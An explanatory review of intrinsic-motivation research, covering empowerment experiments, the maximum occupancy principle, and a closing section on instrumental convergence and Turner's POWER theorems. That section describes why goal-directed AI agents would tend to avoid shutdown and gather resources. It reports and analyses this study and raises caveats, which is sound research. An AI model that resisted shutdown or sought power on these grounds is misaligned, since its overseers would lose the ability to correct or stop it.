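The second test was a simulated bicycle that counted as fallen once it leaned by more than 12 degrees. The rider could shift weight, turn the handlebar or do nothing. The bicycle stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and speeds, and many of the failures started from positions that no rider could have saved. The third test was the "acrobot", a two-link machine like a gymnast on a high bar that can bend only at the hips. It swung up and held a handstand. Jung and colleagues had supplied the balancing skill as a ready-made action, built with standard control theory to stabilise a machine that is already almost in a handstand. Empowerment brought the acrobot to the position where this action was useful and usually selected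 it there.

In a further experiment, the pendulum's controller had to learn the effects of its actions. It added a bonus for actions with uncertain effects, and reached steady performance after three episodes. RMAX, a common learning algorithm set up to minimise an explicit cost, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely the states were divided, but its final performance was somewhat better by that measure. The speed comparison isn't quite fair, because RMAX had to discover where the goal was and learned on a grid, while the empowerment agent used a statistical method that generalises from a few examples to similar states.

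Jung and colleagues had to add artificial noise in all these tests. Without noise, even slightly different torques produce different angles, so every action counts as a separate option and every state gets the maximum score. With too much noise, no two actions have distinguishable effects. The researchers set the amount by trial and error, and chose the shortest horizon that would "achieve the desired effect". So the experiments show that some setting leads to balancing in each system, not that any reasonable setting does. The researchers also concede that their agent would fail if someone wanted the pendulum held at an odd angle, although they consider upright the more natural task. All their tasks involve staying up or falling over, which is probably the kind of task where empowerment does best.

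### Agents that rebuild their world

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in a world of cubic blocks, loosely modelled on the computer game Minecraft. The agent could walk, pick up one block at a time, put it down or destroy it. At each turn, it estimated how many different places it could be in after 15 more steps, and chose the action that led to the highest estimate. The estimate counted only the agent's own location, so blocks mattered only through their effect on where it could go.

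Three agents with different bodies started in identical worlds, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with the lower five layers full of earth. After 1,000 turns, one could tell from the blocks alone how each agent moved:

| Body | What it did to the world |
|---|---|
| Can climb one block at a time | Dug down and used the earth to build staircases |
| Cannot climb | Usually stayed where it was and left the ground flat |
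| Can fly | Removed most of the earth, starting with the middle |

The climber had more empowerment in the world it built than either of the other agents had there, and the flyer's world suited the flyer. So neither of these two simply had a better body. The agent that couldn't climb did badly in almost any world, including its own.

That agent never dug down, because it couldn't have climbed out again. Yet its estimated empowerment included all the places it could have reached by digging. It could have used those options only once, and only by giving up most of its others. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the places from which an agent could return. Ordinary empowerment also counts places where the agent would be stuck, so an agent with many ways to get trapped can still score highly.

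In a second experiment, a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of its world. Touching lava killed the agent, leaving it no options and hence no empowerment. Within 50 turns, the agent usually fetched a block, placed it over the stream and walked across. Picking up the block increased the number of places the agent could be 15 steps later, because it could now build a bridge, and placing the block increased that number again. Every step towards the bridge happened to be an improvement, so the greedy rule succeeded without a plan to build one.

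In a third world, lava spread from one corner. Different runs from the same starting position produced an island, a system of tunnels, and a dam with a trench. The runs differed only in the random sampling that the agents used to estimate their empowerment.

### Estimating empowerment in large systems

The climbing agent had 12 actions per turn, so it had 12¹⁵ possible 15-step sequences, or about 15 thousand trillion. It tried 1,000 at random and counted the places where they ended. If a fraction p of all sequences leads to a given place, m random samples find that place with probability

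1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With 1,000 samples, the agent will almost certainly find a place that one sequence in a hundred reaches, but it has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding one that only one sequence in ten thousand reaches. The estimate is therefore never too high, and the places it misses are mostly those that take skill to reach. Salge and colleagues see some advantages in this. The agent prefers places it can reach by several routes, which it is less likely to lose, and the randomness can free it from a position where the exact calculation would leave it stuck. But an agent that underrates every option requiring a precise series of moves is not quite maximising what it could do. Simple counting also works only in a deterministic world, where a sequence that reaches a place once will always reach it again.

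Building long action sequences from short ones also saves computation. Anthony and colleagues, whose work Salge and colleagues review, keep only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extend the search from where those end. This can lengthen the horizon considerably, but it may discard a sequence that contributes little at first and would have opened up more options later.

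With continuous quantities, the capacity would be infinite if a sensor could register actions with infinite precision. The crudest remedy is to sort the readings into bins, but this can create differences that aren't in the environment. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, but from 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent therefore seems to have more options at 1.5, even though the line is the same everywhere.

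A faster method treats the effect of actions as linear and the noise as a bell curve. For a single action and a single sensor, the sensor reading is S = gA + Z, where g is the gain, or how strongly the action affects the reading, and Z is noise. If the actions have average power P (their mean square) and the noise has variance N, the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + g²P/N).

At g²P/N = 15, this gives 2 bits. The limit on P is necessary because with unlimited force the agent could drown out any noise. With many actions and sensors, standard matrix algebra splits the system into separate channels of this kind, and a procedure called water-filling divides the power among them, giving most to the channels where it has the most effect. The calculation is quick enough for horizons of a hundred steps or more, which are too long to handle by enumerating sequences.

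However, g describes only the effects of small actions. Pushing slightly harder doesn't show whether a key fits a lock, so the method should work better for pendulums than for doors. The result also depends on where the noise enters. If all the noise is in the sensors, an unstable position looks excellent, because instability magnifies the effect of each action. But instability would also magnify any disturbance that enters before the sensors, such as a gust of wind.

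Neural networks can estimate something like empowerment without a model of the world. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to predict what an agent would sense next. One received only the current sensor reading, and the other also received the agent's action. The agent got an extra reward when the second network predicted much better, since the action had then evidently mattered. They compared this agent with a "curious" one, which got its extra reward for unfamiliar readings, and with a baseline that was rewarded only for finishing the task. They trained each agent ten times in each of several small grid worlds.

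| Task | Baseline | Curious agent | Empowerment-inspired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Find a key and open a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Find a key behind one door to open another | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The figures are the average number of time steps before the agent first succeeded consistently. Both extra rewards helped greatly in the first task. In the second, the differences were not statistically significant across all ten runs, and in the third, the empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest by a modest margin. This is decent evidence that the reward can help an agent explore, but weaker evidence about empowerment itself. The networks learn from the actions the agent actually takes, so the reward tracks the mutual information under the agent's current habits. Massari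 and colleagues' own argument relates it only to a lower bound on the capacity, and only under several assumptions about how the two networks encode their inputs. An agent that had always taken the same one of its 100 actions could get a reward close to zero however many options it had.

### When several agents want control

When agents share an environment, one agent's actions can interfere with another's control over what it senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the linear method by treating the other agents' actions as noise on the channel between each agent's actions and its sensors. The program repeatedly adjusts each agent's hypothetical mix of actions to those of the others, until no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing its mix alone. Each agent then takes the real action that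 most increases its empowerment at the next step.

In the smallest case, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it got its pendulum upright and held the other one down through the tendon. When they were about equally strong, both pendulums could end up upright, although each agent then generally had less empowerment than it would have had by dominating. Shah and colleagues use a loose criterion for "upright", which is within one radian (57 degrees) of the vertical. When they had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could get its pendulum upright at torques too weak for it to do so alone.

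The larger case was a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed, with a built-in tendency to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Without empowerment, they soon all flew the same way, and each lost most of its influence over its own heading. When each agent also steered to maximise that influence, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, a pattern nobody had programmed. In a variant with 100 agents, all but one acted to increase the empowerment of a single "leader", and the leader ended up flying in the opposite direction to the rest.

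Real flocks don't usually look like this, and an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner came closer. Its agents maximised the number of different *views* they could have in future, and stayed together, lined up and avoided collisions. Shah and colleagues emphasise the choice of sensor in explaining the contrast, though the two models differ in other ways too. If they are right, "keep your options open" predicts either a united flock or a divided one, depending on what the modeller assumes a bird cares about sensing.

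### What noise can do and what an agent can do

The relation to causal entropic forces is easiest to see with the whole future path in place of the final sensor reading. Call the path X. Then

I(A; X) = H(X) − H(X | A).

The first term is a path entropy, the quantity that Wissner-Gross and Freer want to increase. The second is the variety that remains once the agent's actions are fixed, which is due to noise. Suppose an agent can go left or right. In a calm place, each choice leads to its own destination. In a windy place, the wind carries the agent to one of eight destinations at random, whatever it does. If the agent chooses by tossing a coin, the entropy is 1 bit in the calm place and 3 bits in the windy one, so the entropic force pushes the agent towards the wind. Empowerment is 1 bit in the calm place and zero in the windy one, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids the wind.

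When the actions are the only source of variety, the second term is zero and the two quantities coincide. Tiomkin, Nemenman, Polani and Tishby (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, formalise the connection by generalising empowerment to action sequences and stretches of future states of any length, which makes a version of causal entropic forcing a special case. Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations illustrate roughly why. If the random kicks to the cart are treated as actions, the variety of paths they cause equals the information that the paths carry about the kicks. The correspondence is only with a version of the original theory because the kicks in the simulations follow a fixed bell curve, while empowerment uses whichever distribution of actions maximises that information.

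Kappen's objection that the force is zero when the kicks are equally strong everywhere has a counterpart in empowerment. A complete and exact record of the path reveals every kick, wherever the system started, so empowerment is the same everywhere, as it is for an agent that senses all its past actions. Empowerment researchers avoid this by giving the agent imperfect sensors, so that two paths count as different only if they end far enough apart, which happens more readily near an upright pole than near a hanging one. The same change would make the causal entropic force nonzero. But the force would then depend on how finely someone can see, so it would be a fact about an observer, or about an agent with particular senses, rather than a law about carts and poles.

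Salge and colleagues had suggested a more physical link in their 2013 review. They write that if the principle of maximum entropy production, which Ball also mentioned, could be derived from basic physics, Wissner-Gross and Freer's work would show how a simpler "proto-empowerment" could arise before any organisms existed. They add that attempts to derive it had so far failed.

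## The maximum occupancy principle: acting in order to keep acting

An agent that maximises empowerment may walk to the middle of a maze and stop there, with dozens of options that it never uses. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues think the goal is to use them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, agents act to pass through as many different sequences of actions and states as they can, for as long as they can. They eat because moving takes energy, and they avoid death because it would stop them from moving.

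In an early preprint, *Seeking entropy*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and Moreno-Bote (2022) called this the "ultimate goal" of intelligence. In the journal version (*Nature Communications*, July 2024), Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues called it "a major goal" in the discussion but still wrote of "the goal of behavior" in the abstract.

### Why give up on rewards?

Most theories of behaviour describe agents as maximising a reward, such as food, money or points in a game. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that, outside games, somebody has to decide what the reward is. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner could reward it for the weight of the dust it collects, the volume of the dust or the energy it saves, and the task doesn't determine which to choose. They add that few people would accept money or food as the only goal of a living thing, and that pursuing either excessively is usually seen as a sign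 of a disorder. Behaviour is also more varied than maximising reward would require. Babies of 7 to 12 months babble with their voices and their hands, and animals' choices remain highly variable even in well-defined tasks.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that rewards matter because they allow an agent to keep exploring. This reverses the usual explanation, in which agents explore because it leads to larger rewards later.

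These observations are evidence against the idea that food or money is the only goal. They are weaker evidence against the idea that agents pursue a mixture of rewards, and an animal whose surroundings might change still has reason to explore so that it can find food later. The case for the principle therefore depends mostly on what behaviour it can produce.

### What the agent maximises

The value of a state s is the expected discounted sum of two entropies:

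V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ) ], starting from s₀ = s.

H(A | s_t) is the entropy of the agent's action in its current state. H(S′ | s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the next state once the action is fixed, which is the noise that empowerment subtracts. Here the noise adds to the agent's reward if β is positive and adds nothing if β is zero. The weight α must be positive, and only the ratio β/α affects behaviour. In most of the experiments β is zero, so the agent maximises only the entropy of its own actions.

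Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive entropy from a few conditions on what "occupying" a path should mean. Suppose a step with probability p earns the agent occupancy C(p). C should change smoothly with p and fall as p rises, because an unlikely step takes the agent to a place it would otherwise leave empty. The expected occupancy of a two-step path should also equal that of the first step plus that of the second. The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so C has to turn products into sums, and they prove that only C(p) = −k ln p, with k a positive constant, meets all the conditions. For example, if occupancy is measured in bits, a step with probability ½ earns 1 and a following step with probability ¼ earns 2, so the whole path, with probability ⅛, earns 3. The expected occupancy is the average of −k ln p, which is k times the entropy.

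"Unlikely" here means unlikely under the agent's own policy, not rarely visited in the past. An agent driven by curiosity loses interest in a room once it has nothing left to learn there, but an occupancy agent values a familiar room as much as a new one with the same possibilities.

The proof covers only a special case of the objective. In the proof, p is the joint probability of an action and the next state, which gives the two entropies equal weight, and every step counts the same. The separate weights and the discount factor are additional choices. The weights make no difference in a fully predictable world, where the state entropy is always zero, but they matter a good deal in some of the experiments.

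### How it chooses

The policy that maximises this value is

π*(a | s) = (1/Z(s)) exp{ [ β H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ] / α },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, V* is the value under the best policy, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The value of the state itself is V*(s) = α ln Z(s). An action's probability therefore grows exponentially with the entropy it leads to. With α = 1, an action that leads to one more bit of discounted future entropy is twice as likely. To find the values, a program can start from any guess and repeatedly recompute each state's value from those of its neighbours. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges to the same answer.

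The corridor with a drain shows how the rule works. The robot's only action in the drain, D, is to stay put, and we set α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9. Solving the equations gives values of 8.74 bits at A, 8.44 at B, 7.60 at C and zero at D. For comparison, a robot that could toss a fair coin forever would have a value of 10 bits. From B, the robot goes left about two times in three. From C, it steps into the drain about once in 195 visits and otherwise goes left.

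An absorbing state has a value of zero because, from then on, only one action is available and only one thing can happen. Entropy over a list of actions is never negative, so no state can have a lower value. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore say that the framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". They add that absorbing states, unlike rewards, specify only what an agent should avoid, not what it should accomplish.

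The instinct isn't absolute, because the formula gives every available action some probability, including the fatal ones. The robot in the corridor will therefore eventually fall into the drain. Starting from B, it lasts about 1,650 steps on average, compared with 10 for a robot that chooses every move by coin toss. With γ = 0.5, the first robot lasts only about 16 steps.

The value of zero also depends on how the modeller counts actions and measures variety. Researchers in reinforcement learning often use relative entropy, with a default policy as the reference. If the default is to choose uniformly, the agent's score at each step is H(A | s) − ln |A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of available actions. An agent that chooses uniformly then scores zero whether it has nine actions or one, so it has no reason to prefer life to death. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated such an agent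 in a world with limited food, it died very quickly. With plain entropy and β = 0, their objective is the same as that of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero, as they acknowledge. Entropy in that method normally helps an agent explore while it pursues a reward, and the main novelty here is the claim that the agent can do without the reward.

### Four experiments on behaviour

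The first simulated world has four rooms of 5 by 5 squares, joined by narrow openings, with food in one corner of each room. The agent can step in eight directions or stay where it is, except where walls block it. Each step uses one unit of energy, the agent can store up to 100 units, and it dies at zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared this agent with a random walker and with a "reward agent", which got one point for every step it stayed alive and a hundred-thousandth of a point for reaching food.

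Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent moved through all four rooms and visited every square unless the food supplied little energy. When its energy was low, it walked to the food with little or no variation. The reward agent spent most of its time near one food source. The random walker starved early, after 129 steps in one episode in the preprint.

In a further test of whether food is only a means, the researchers varied how much energy the agent could store. With a small store it ate often, and with a large one it ignored the food most of the time. An agent that valued eating for its own sake would have no reason to eat less when it could store more.

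In the second world, the agent is a mouse chased by a simulated cat. The mouse has a home that the cat can't enter, but the only food is in a corner of the open area outside. An obstacle in that area leaves a gap above and a gap below. The cat moves partly at random, but when both moves are possible, it is about 55 times as likely to move straight towards the mouse as straight away from it. The occupancy agent often approached the cat and then ran around the obstacle, drawing the cat after it and leaving the food unguarded. It kept away from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked capture to eat when it was close to starving.

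The maximum occupancy agent made about as many clockwise circuits as counterclockwise ones. The reward agent, which got a point for each step it stayed alive, made up to 90 per cent of its circuits clockwise. This is largely because a reward maximiser takes the better of two routes however small the advantage, while an agent following the exponential rule uses two nearly equal routes about equally often.

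The third experiment uses a cart with a pole that starts near the vertical. The agent can push the cart hard or gently in either direction, or do nothing, and it dies if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches either end of its track. The occupancy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call "dancing", while the agent rewarded for survival held it close to upright. In the preprint's version, the occupancy agent survived every episode of 100,000 steps (about 33 minutes of simulated time). Its discount factor was 0.96 and each step lasted a fiftieth of a second, so in effect it looked only about half a second ahead.

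The fourth agent is a four-legged robot in a physics simulator. It dies if its torso falls too low or rises too high. The researchers couldn't solve the equations exactly because the states and forces vary continuously, so they trained neural networks to approximate the best policy. The occupancy agent learned to stay up, walk around, spin and sometimes jump. The agent rewarded for survival also learned to stay up, but it covered less ground and stayed in almost the same place for long periods.

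When the researchers gave the robot a limited supply of energy and put food some distance away, the occupancy agent went directly to the food and then made random excursions from it. It arrived sooner than the reward agents and took more varied routes. The researchers trained five reward agents but left one out because it often failed to reach the food, which if anything makes the reward agents' results look better. In a later workshop paper, *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, occupancy agents in navigation tasks were drawn to objects that they could play with or use as tools to reach more of their surroundings.

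With continuous forces, entropy can fall below zero if the range of forces is narrow enough. An agent that had to move very precisely to stay alive could therefore, in principle, score higher by falling over. This didn't happen with the four-legged robot because it had enough freedom of movement.

### Matching the lifetimes

An agent that always takes the best action will behave less variably than one that maximises variety. To make the comparison fairer, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the reward agents partly random. At each step, the agent chose a random action with probability ε and otherwise took the action it valued most. They adjusted ε until the reward agent lived about as long on average as the occupancy agent, which gave values of 0.45 in the four rooms and 0.06 in a typical version of the cat-and-mouse world. In the main cart-pole comparison ε was zero, but they repeated it in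 the supplement with matched lifetimes, and the reward agent still showed much less variety.

The corridor example illustrates what such matching can show. The table gives each robot's average lifespan starting from B and the average entropy of its choices while it is alive.

| Robot | Average life | Entropy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin everywhere | 10 steps | 1 bit |
| Occupancy agent, γ = 0.9 | 1,650 steps | 0.85 bits |
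| Rewarded for survival, ε = 0.17 | 1,650 steps | 0.42 bits |
| Rewarded for survival, ε = 0, tosses a coin between equally good actions | Unlimited | 0.80 bits |

The occupancy agent shows about twice as much variety as the matched reward agent over the same lifespan. It is random at A and B, where a step to the right does no harm, and careful at C. The reward agent with ε = 0.17 is equally random everywhere, so it has to be cautious at A and B to make up for the risks it runs at C.

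An agent rewarded for survival doesn't have to behave rigidly. Such a robot has no reason to prefer one safe move to another, so if it chooses at random between equally good actions, it can wander freely between the three squares and never fall in. In the four rooms, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the reward agent a tiny bonus for food mainly to break such ties, and the bonus may partly explain why the agent lingered by the food.

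The cart-pole has a similar problem. If the physics is perfectly predictable and the agent makes no random errors, every position from which it can survive for ever is equally good. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that the reward agent stays upright because this is the safest position. But an exact survival-maximiser would gain nothing from a margin of safety, so the preference probably comes from the coarse grid on which the program approximated the values. In the preprint, a very small penalty for leaning and moving broke the ties. The journal version dropped the penalty, and the agent still stayed upright.

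### When noise counts as freedom

When β is above zero, the agent also values uncertainty about what its actions will lead to. In a variant of the four rooms, every action taken in one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room. A larger discount factor reduced that time, because food is hard to reach reliably when moves have random effects. So foresight can keep an occupancy agent out of such places, but it has to outweigh a preference for unpredictable outcomes that is built into the objective.

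This preference can shorten an agent's life, as the noisy version of the cart-pole shows. In the right half of the track, each push failed with probability η, and the cart then moved as if the agent had done nothing. Agents with β = 0 avoided this half, whereas agents with β above zero spent more time there as β increased. At β = 1, agents spent the most time there when η was intermediate. This makes sense, because a push that always works or always fails adds no entropy, and one that fails half the time adds a full bit. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that life expectancy can "decrease significantly", and plot lifetimes for several values of β and η in the supplement.

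A rough calculation shows why an agent with a survival instinct would accept this. If it could choose uniformly among its five actions without dropping the pole, it would earn log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per step. In the noisy half, if half of all pushes fail and noise has the same weight as action, each of the four real pushes adds 1 bit, raising the average to 3.12 bits. At the experiment's γ of 0.99, 136 steps there (2.7 seconds) followed by death are worth slightly more than an endless life in the quiet half. No real controller could act so freely, but the example shows that the agent values survival only for the entropy it makes possible, so it can prefer a short life with more entropy per step to a longer one with less.

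The outcome was milder for the four-legged robot. The researchers added noise in half of its world by shifting each sensed coordinate up or down by a small percentage. Shifts of 1 per cent attracted agents with β above zero and had no clear effect on those with β at zero. At 5 and 7 per cent, agents with a zero or small β avoided the noisy half, where they were more likely to fall, while those with a larger β still tended to go there. Survival hardly changed. The bonus for noise was the same at 1 per cent as at 7, because entropy depends on how likely the outcomes are, not on how much they differ.

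Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also use state entropy to model what they call a basic form of altruism. An agent shares a 5 by 5 arena with a pet that moves at random. A fence down the middle stops the pet but not the agent, which can open or close the fence with a lever in one corner. At β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. As β rose to 1, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, which meant giving up some use of the lever but let the pet move through the whole arena.

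"Altruism" seems too strong a word for this. The pet's position is part of the agent's own state, so a freely moving pet makes the agent's next state less predictable. A ball bouncing at random behind the fence would have the same effect. The agent would also have no reason to help a pet that wanted to sit still. The experiment does show that one agent's pursuit of variety can increase another's freedom, at least when the second agent acts at random and can't harm the first.

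### Against empowerment and active inference

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested agents based on the two theories they consider closest to their own. In the four rooms, an agent that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, the empowerment agent kept the pole nearly vertical. Before running this comparison, they had written in the preprint that such agents reach the upright position and "cease behavior". In the journal version, the agent kept making small corrections, but its path was highly predictable, and its only randomness came from errors in estimating empowerment.

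The active inference agent looked 200 steps ahead and chose actions to bring its predicted future states close to a target distribution, which describes the states it ought to be in. When the target in the four rooms favoured the food even slightly, the agent settled on the food square. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the agent's best policy is deterministic except where actions tie. The quantity it minimises is an average over its actions, so mixing a worse action with the best one never helps. The occupancy objective, by contrast, has an entropy term that rewards mixing. They also prove that, in a predictable world with an endless discounted future, an active inference agent that prefers all living states equally is equivalent to an agent rewarded for survival.

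The occupancy objective also has a practical advantage over empowerment. Entropy adds up from step to step, so an agent can plan with it using standard methods, whereas the mutual information between a series of actions and the resulting states is generally not the sum of the values for each step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would give an additive approximation to empowerment, because the agent would then prefer actions with predictable results.

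The comparison favours the occupancy agent, which aims at variety and produces the most of it. An agent can keep its empowerment high by standing still, and active inference agents seek out the states that suit them, where steady behaviour counts as success. The occupancy agent also looked further ahead. Its discount factor of 0.99 gave considerable weight to steps a hundred moves away, while the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead in the four rooms. The active inference agent could see its exact state, so it had no need to explore to reduce uncertainty, an important reason for varied behaviour in other versions of that theory.

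If all three theories are meant to describe animals, it is fair to test them on variability, since animals behave variably. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues fitted none of their agents to animal data, and an animal might vary its behaviour for other reasons, such as to confuse predators or to check whether its surroundings have changed. A better test would be to observe a well-fed mouse in a safe, unchanging enclosure that it knows completely. A mouse that maximises occupancy should keep varying its routes indefinitely, whereas one that explores only to learn should gradually stop.

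## Options as means: when an agent with goals keeps them and when it uses them

An agent that keeps its options open for the sake of something else can stop once it knows which option it wants, just as the mouse that explores only to learn can stop once it has learned. Computer scientists and philosophers came to this view by asking what agents with very different goals would have in common, and economists came to it by asking when it is better to delay a decision.

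### Useful for almost any goal

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic AI drives": to protect themselves, keep their desires from changing, improve themselves and acquire resources, whatever their other goals. Bostrom made a similar argument and combined it with his orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate the digits of π. It would calculate more digits with more computers and none if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to gather computers and stay switched on, even though neither is a goal in itself.

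Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises from such cases. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they help with so many goals. He lists survival, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He does not list options, but survival and resources are useful largely because they leave an agent able to do many different things.

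"Drive" is a misleading word for this. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Omohundro's drives are really actions. The machine in the example stays switched on because that helps it produce digits of π, not because it has a separate urge to survive. If switching itself off would somehow produce more digits, it would do that instead.

### Two doors

Turner and colleagues make the argument precise by asking how many goals favour each action. In a simple example, an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a single room, and the right door leads to a landing from which the agent can enter either of two other rooms. The agent can't leave a room once inside, and it cares only about where it ends up. Each goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three rooms in some order, so there are six possible goals.

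| Left room | First right-hand room | Second right-hand room | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six goals favour the right door, because each room is best under two goals and two of the three rooms are on the right. If the right door led to nine rooms instead of two, nine goals in ten would favour it.

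Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the same numbers for a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Four of the six goals favour staying alive, though none gives survival special weight. Death, or shutdown, is one of several end points. Turner and colleagues point out that in the full game, a player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other end points.

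The ratio can be much less lopsided. If each of the four places in the corridor with a drain has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot cares about its average reward over an endless future, the drain is the best place to end up for 11 goals in 32, or about a third. There are few alternatives to the drain because the robot can stay forever only there or against the wall at A, and has to keep moving at B and C.

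In the hall, going right keeps two rooms available only until the agent enters the better one, where it stays. Even if it could walk back and forth between the two right-hand rooms, it would gain nothing, because staying in the better room is always at least as good as alternating. An agent that maximises occupancy would keep moving. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because the framework defines a goal as a set of rewards for being in particular states, which excludes a preference for variety.

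### Measuring POWER

Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

R is a goal, drawn at random from some distribution, that assigns a reward to every state. V*_R(s, γ) is the discounted total reward that the best policy for that goal would collect from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

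Suppose the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent is perfectly patient. If it can reach n end points, its POWER is the expected value of the highest of n rewards, which is n/(n + 1). That gives ½ inside any of the rooms, ⅔ on the landing and ¾ in the hall. A tenth end point would add less than a hundredth. POWER stays below 1, whereas empowerment grows with log n, without limit. On these assumptions, an agent with a goal has good reason to want a second option, but each further option adds less, and a thousandth would add almost nothing.

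POWER can also measure control that empowerment does not. For example, a restaurant might offer two starters and two desserts, either on set menus that pair each starter with its own dessert or à la carte, where a diner can combine them freely. Either way, two states are possible after the first course and two after the second, so empowerment is the same at each horizon. POWER is higher à la carte, because the diner's favourite starter and favourite dessert may be on different set menus. Turner and colleagues, whose own example has this structure, accept that one could adjust empowerment to reflect the difference by counting whole paths.

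Even so, the action that leads to the most POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. In another of their examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and going north-east to one with ⅔, yet north-east is the better first step for two-thirds of goals. An agent that already knows what it wants heads straight for it, and for most goals, going north for the extra end point is a detour.

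### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. It compares sets of long-run outcomes, such as staying in one room or going round a loop. Suppose swapping some state labels turns every outcome in a smaller set into an outcome in a larger one, and neither set shares states with the remaining outcomes. Then, for most goals, the larger set is at least as likely to contain the best outcome.

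"Most" here refers to a count. One takes any goal, reassigns its rewards to the states in every possible order, as in the table, and counts how many of the resulting versions favor each set. At least as many favor the larger set as the smaller one. This avoids having to say how likely each goal is, but it treats every reordering as equal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reorderings may be more likely in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards, but they add that designers may find it hard to avoid the ones that encourage harmful power-seeking.

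If an agent could settle in any of several states, for most goals it won't settle in one particular state chosen in advance. The result about shutdown is a special case of this. The agent can't leave the shutdown state, so it tends to avoid entering it at all. It also tends not to stay forever at one given spot in the middle of a room, but it may well pass through that spot on the way to somewhere else.

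Patience matters because the extra end points may take longer to reach. If the landing has a random reward too, the share of goals that favour the right door is ½ + γ/6. At γ = 0 the share is one-half, because only the next state counts and the landing's reward is equally likely to be higher or lower than the left room's. As γ approaches 1, the share rises to two-thirds. Turner and colleagues prove some results for every discount factor, but those results require one branch to contain a step-by-step copy of the other. The average-reward theorem requires a looser match, but Turner and colleagues leave open how far its conclusion about the best outcome holds for agents that discount the future slightly.

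The theorem also assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is perfect for its goal. Assuming a perfect policy can overstate an agent's power. Some choice of numbers would win next week's lottery, but few people would say that a ticket-buyer has the power to win it. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with an astronomical number of actions. One path leads to two end points that are easy to find, and another leads to three, two of which each require one exact action. The second path has more POWER, but an agent that is still learning would do better on the first. They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows, and they caution that the theorem does not prove that superintelligent machines would seek power.

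### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli replace perfection with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a goal, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit if a fixed swap turns every setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost into one that sends him to the fruit. At least as many settings then lead to the fruit as to the ghost. If n such swaps exist and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the fruit as to the ghost.

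An agent that chooses the best outcome meets the condition, and so does a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only on a 1. A rule that always goes to the ghost does not meet it. The result therefore covers far more agents than the original theorem, but it explains less. The rule that reads a number has no goals, so its options can't be a means to anything, and it avoids the ghost because only one of the six numbers leads there.

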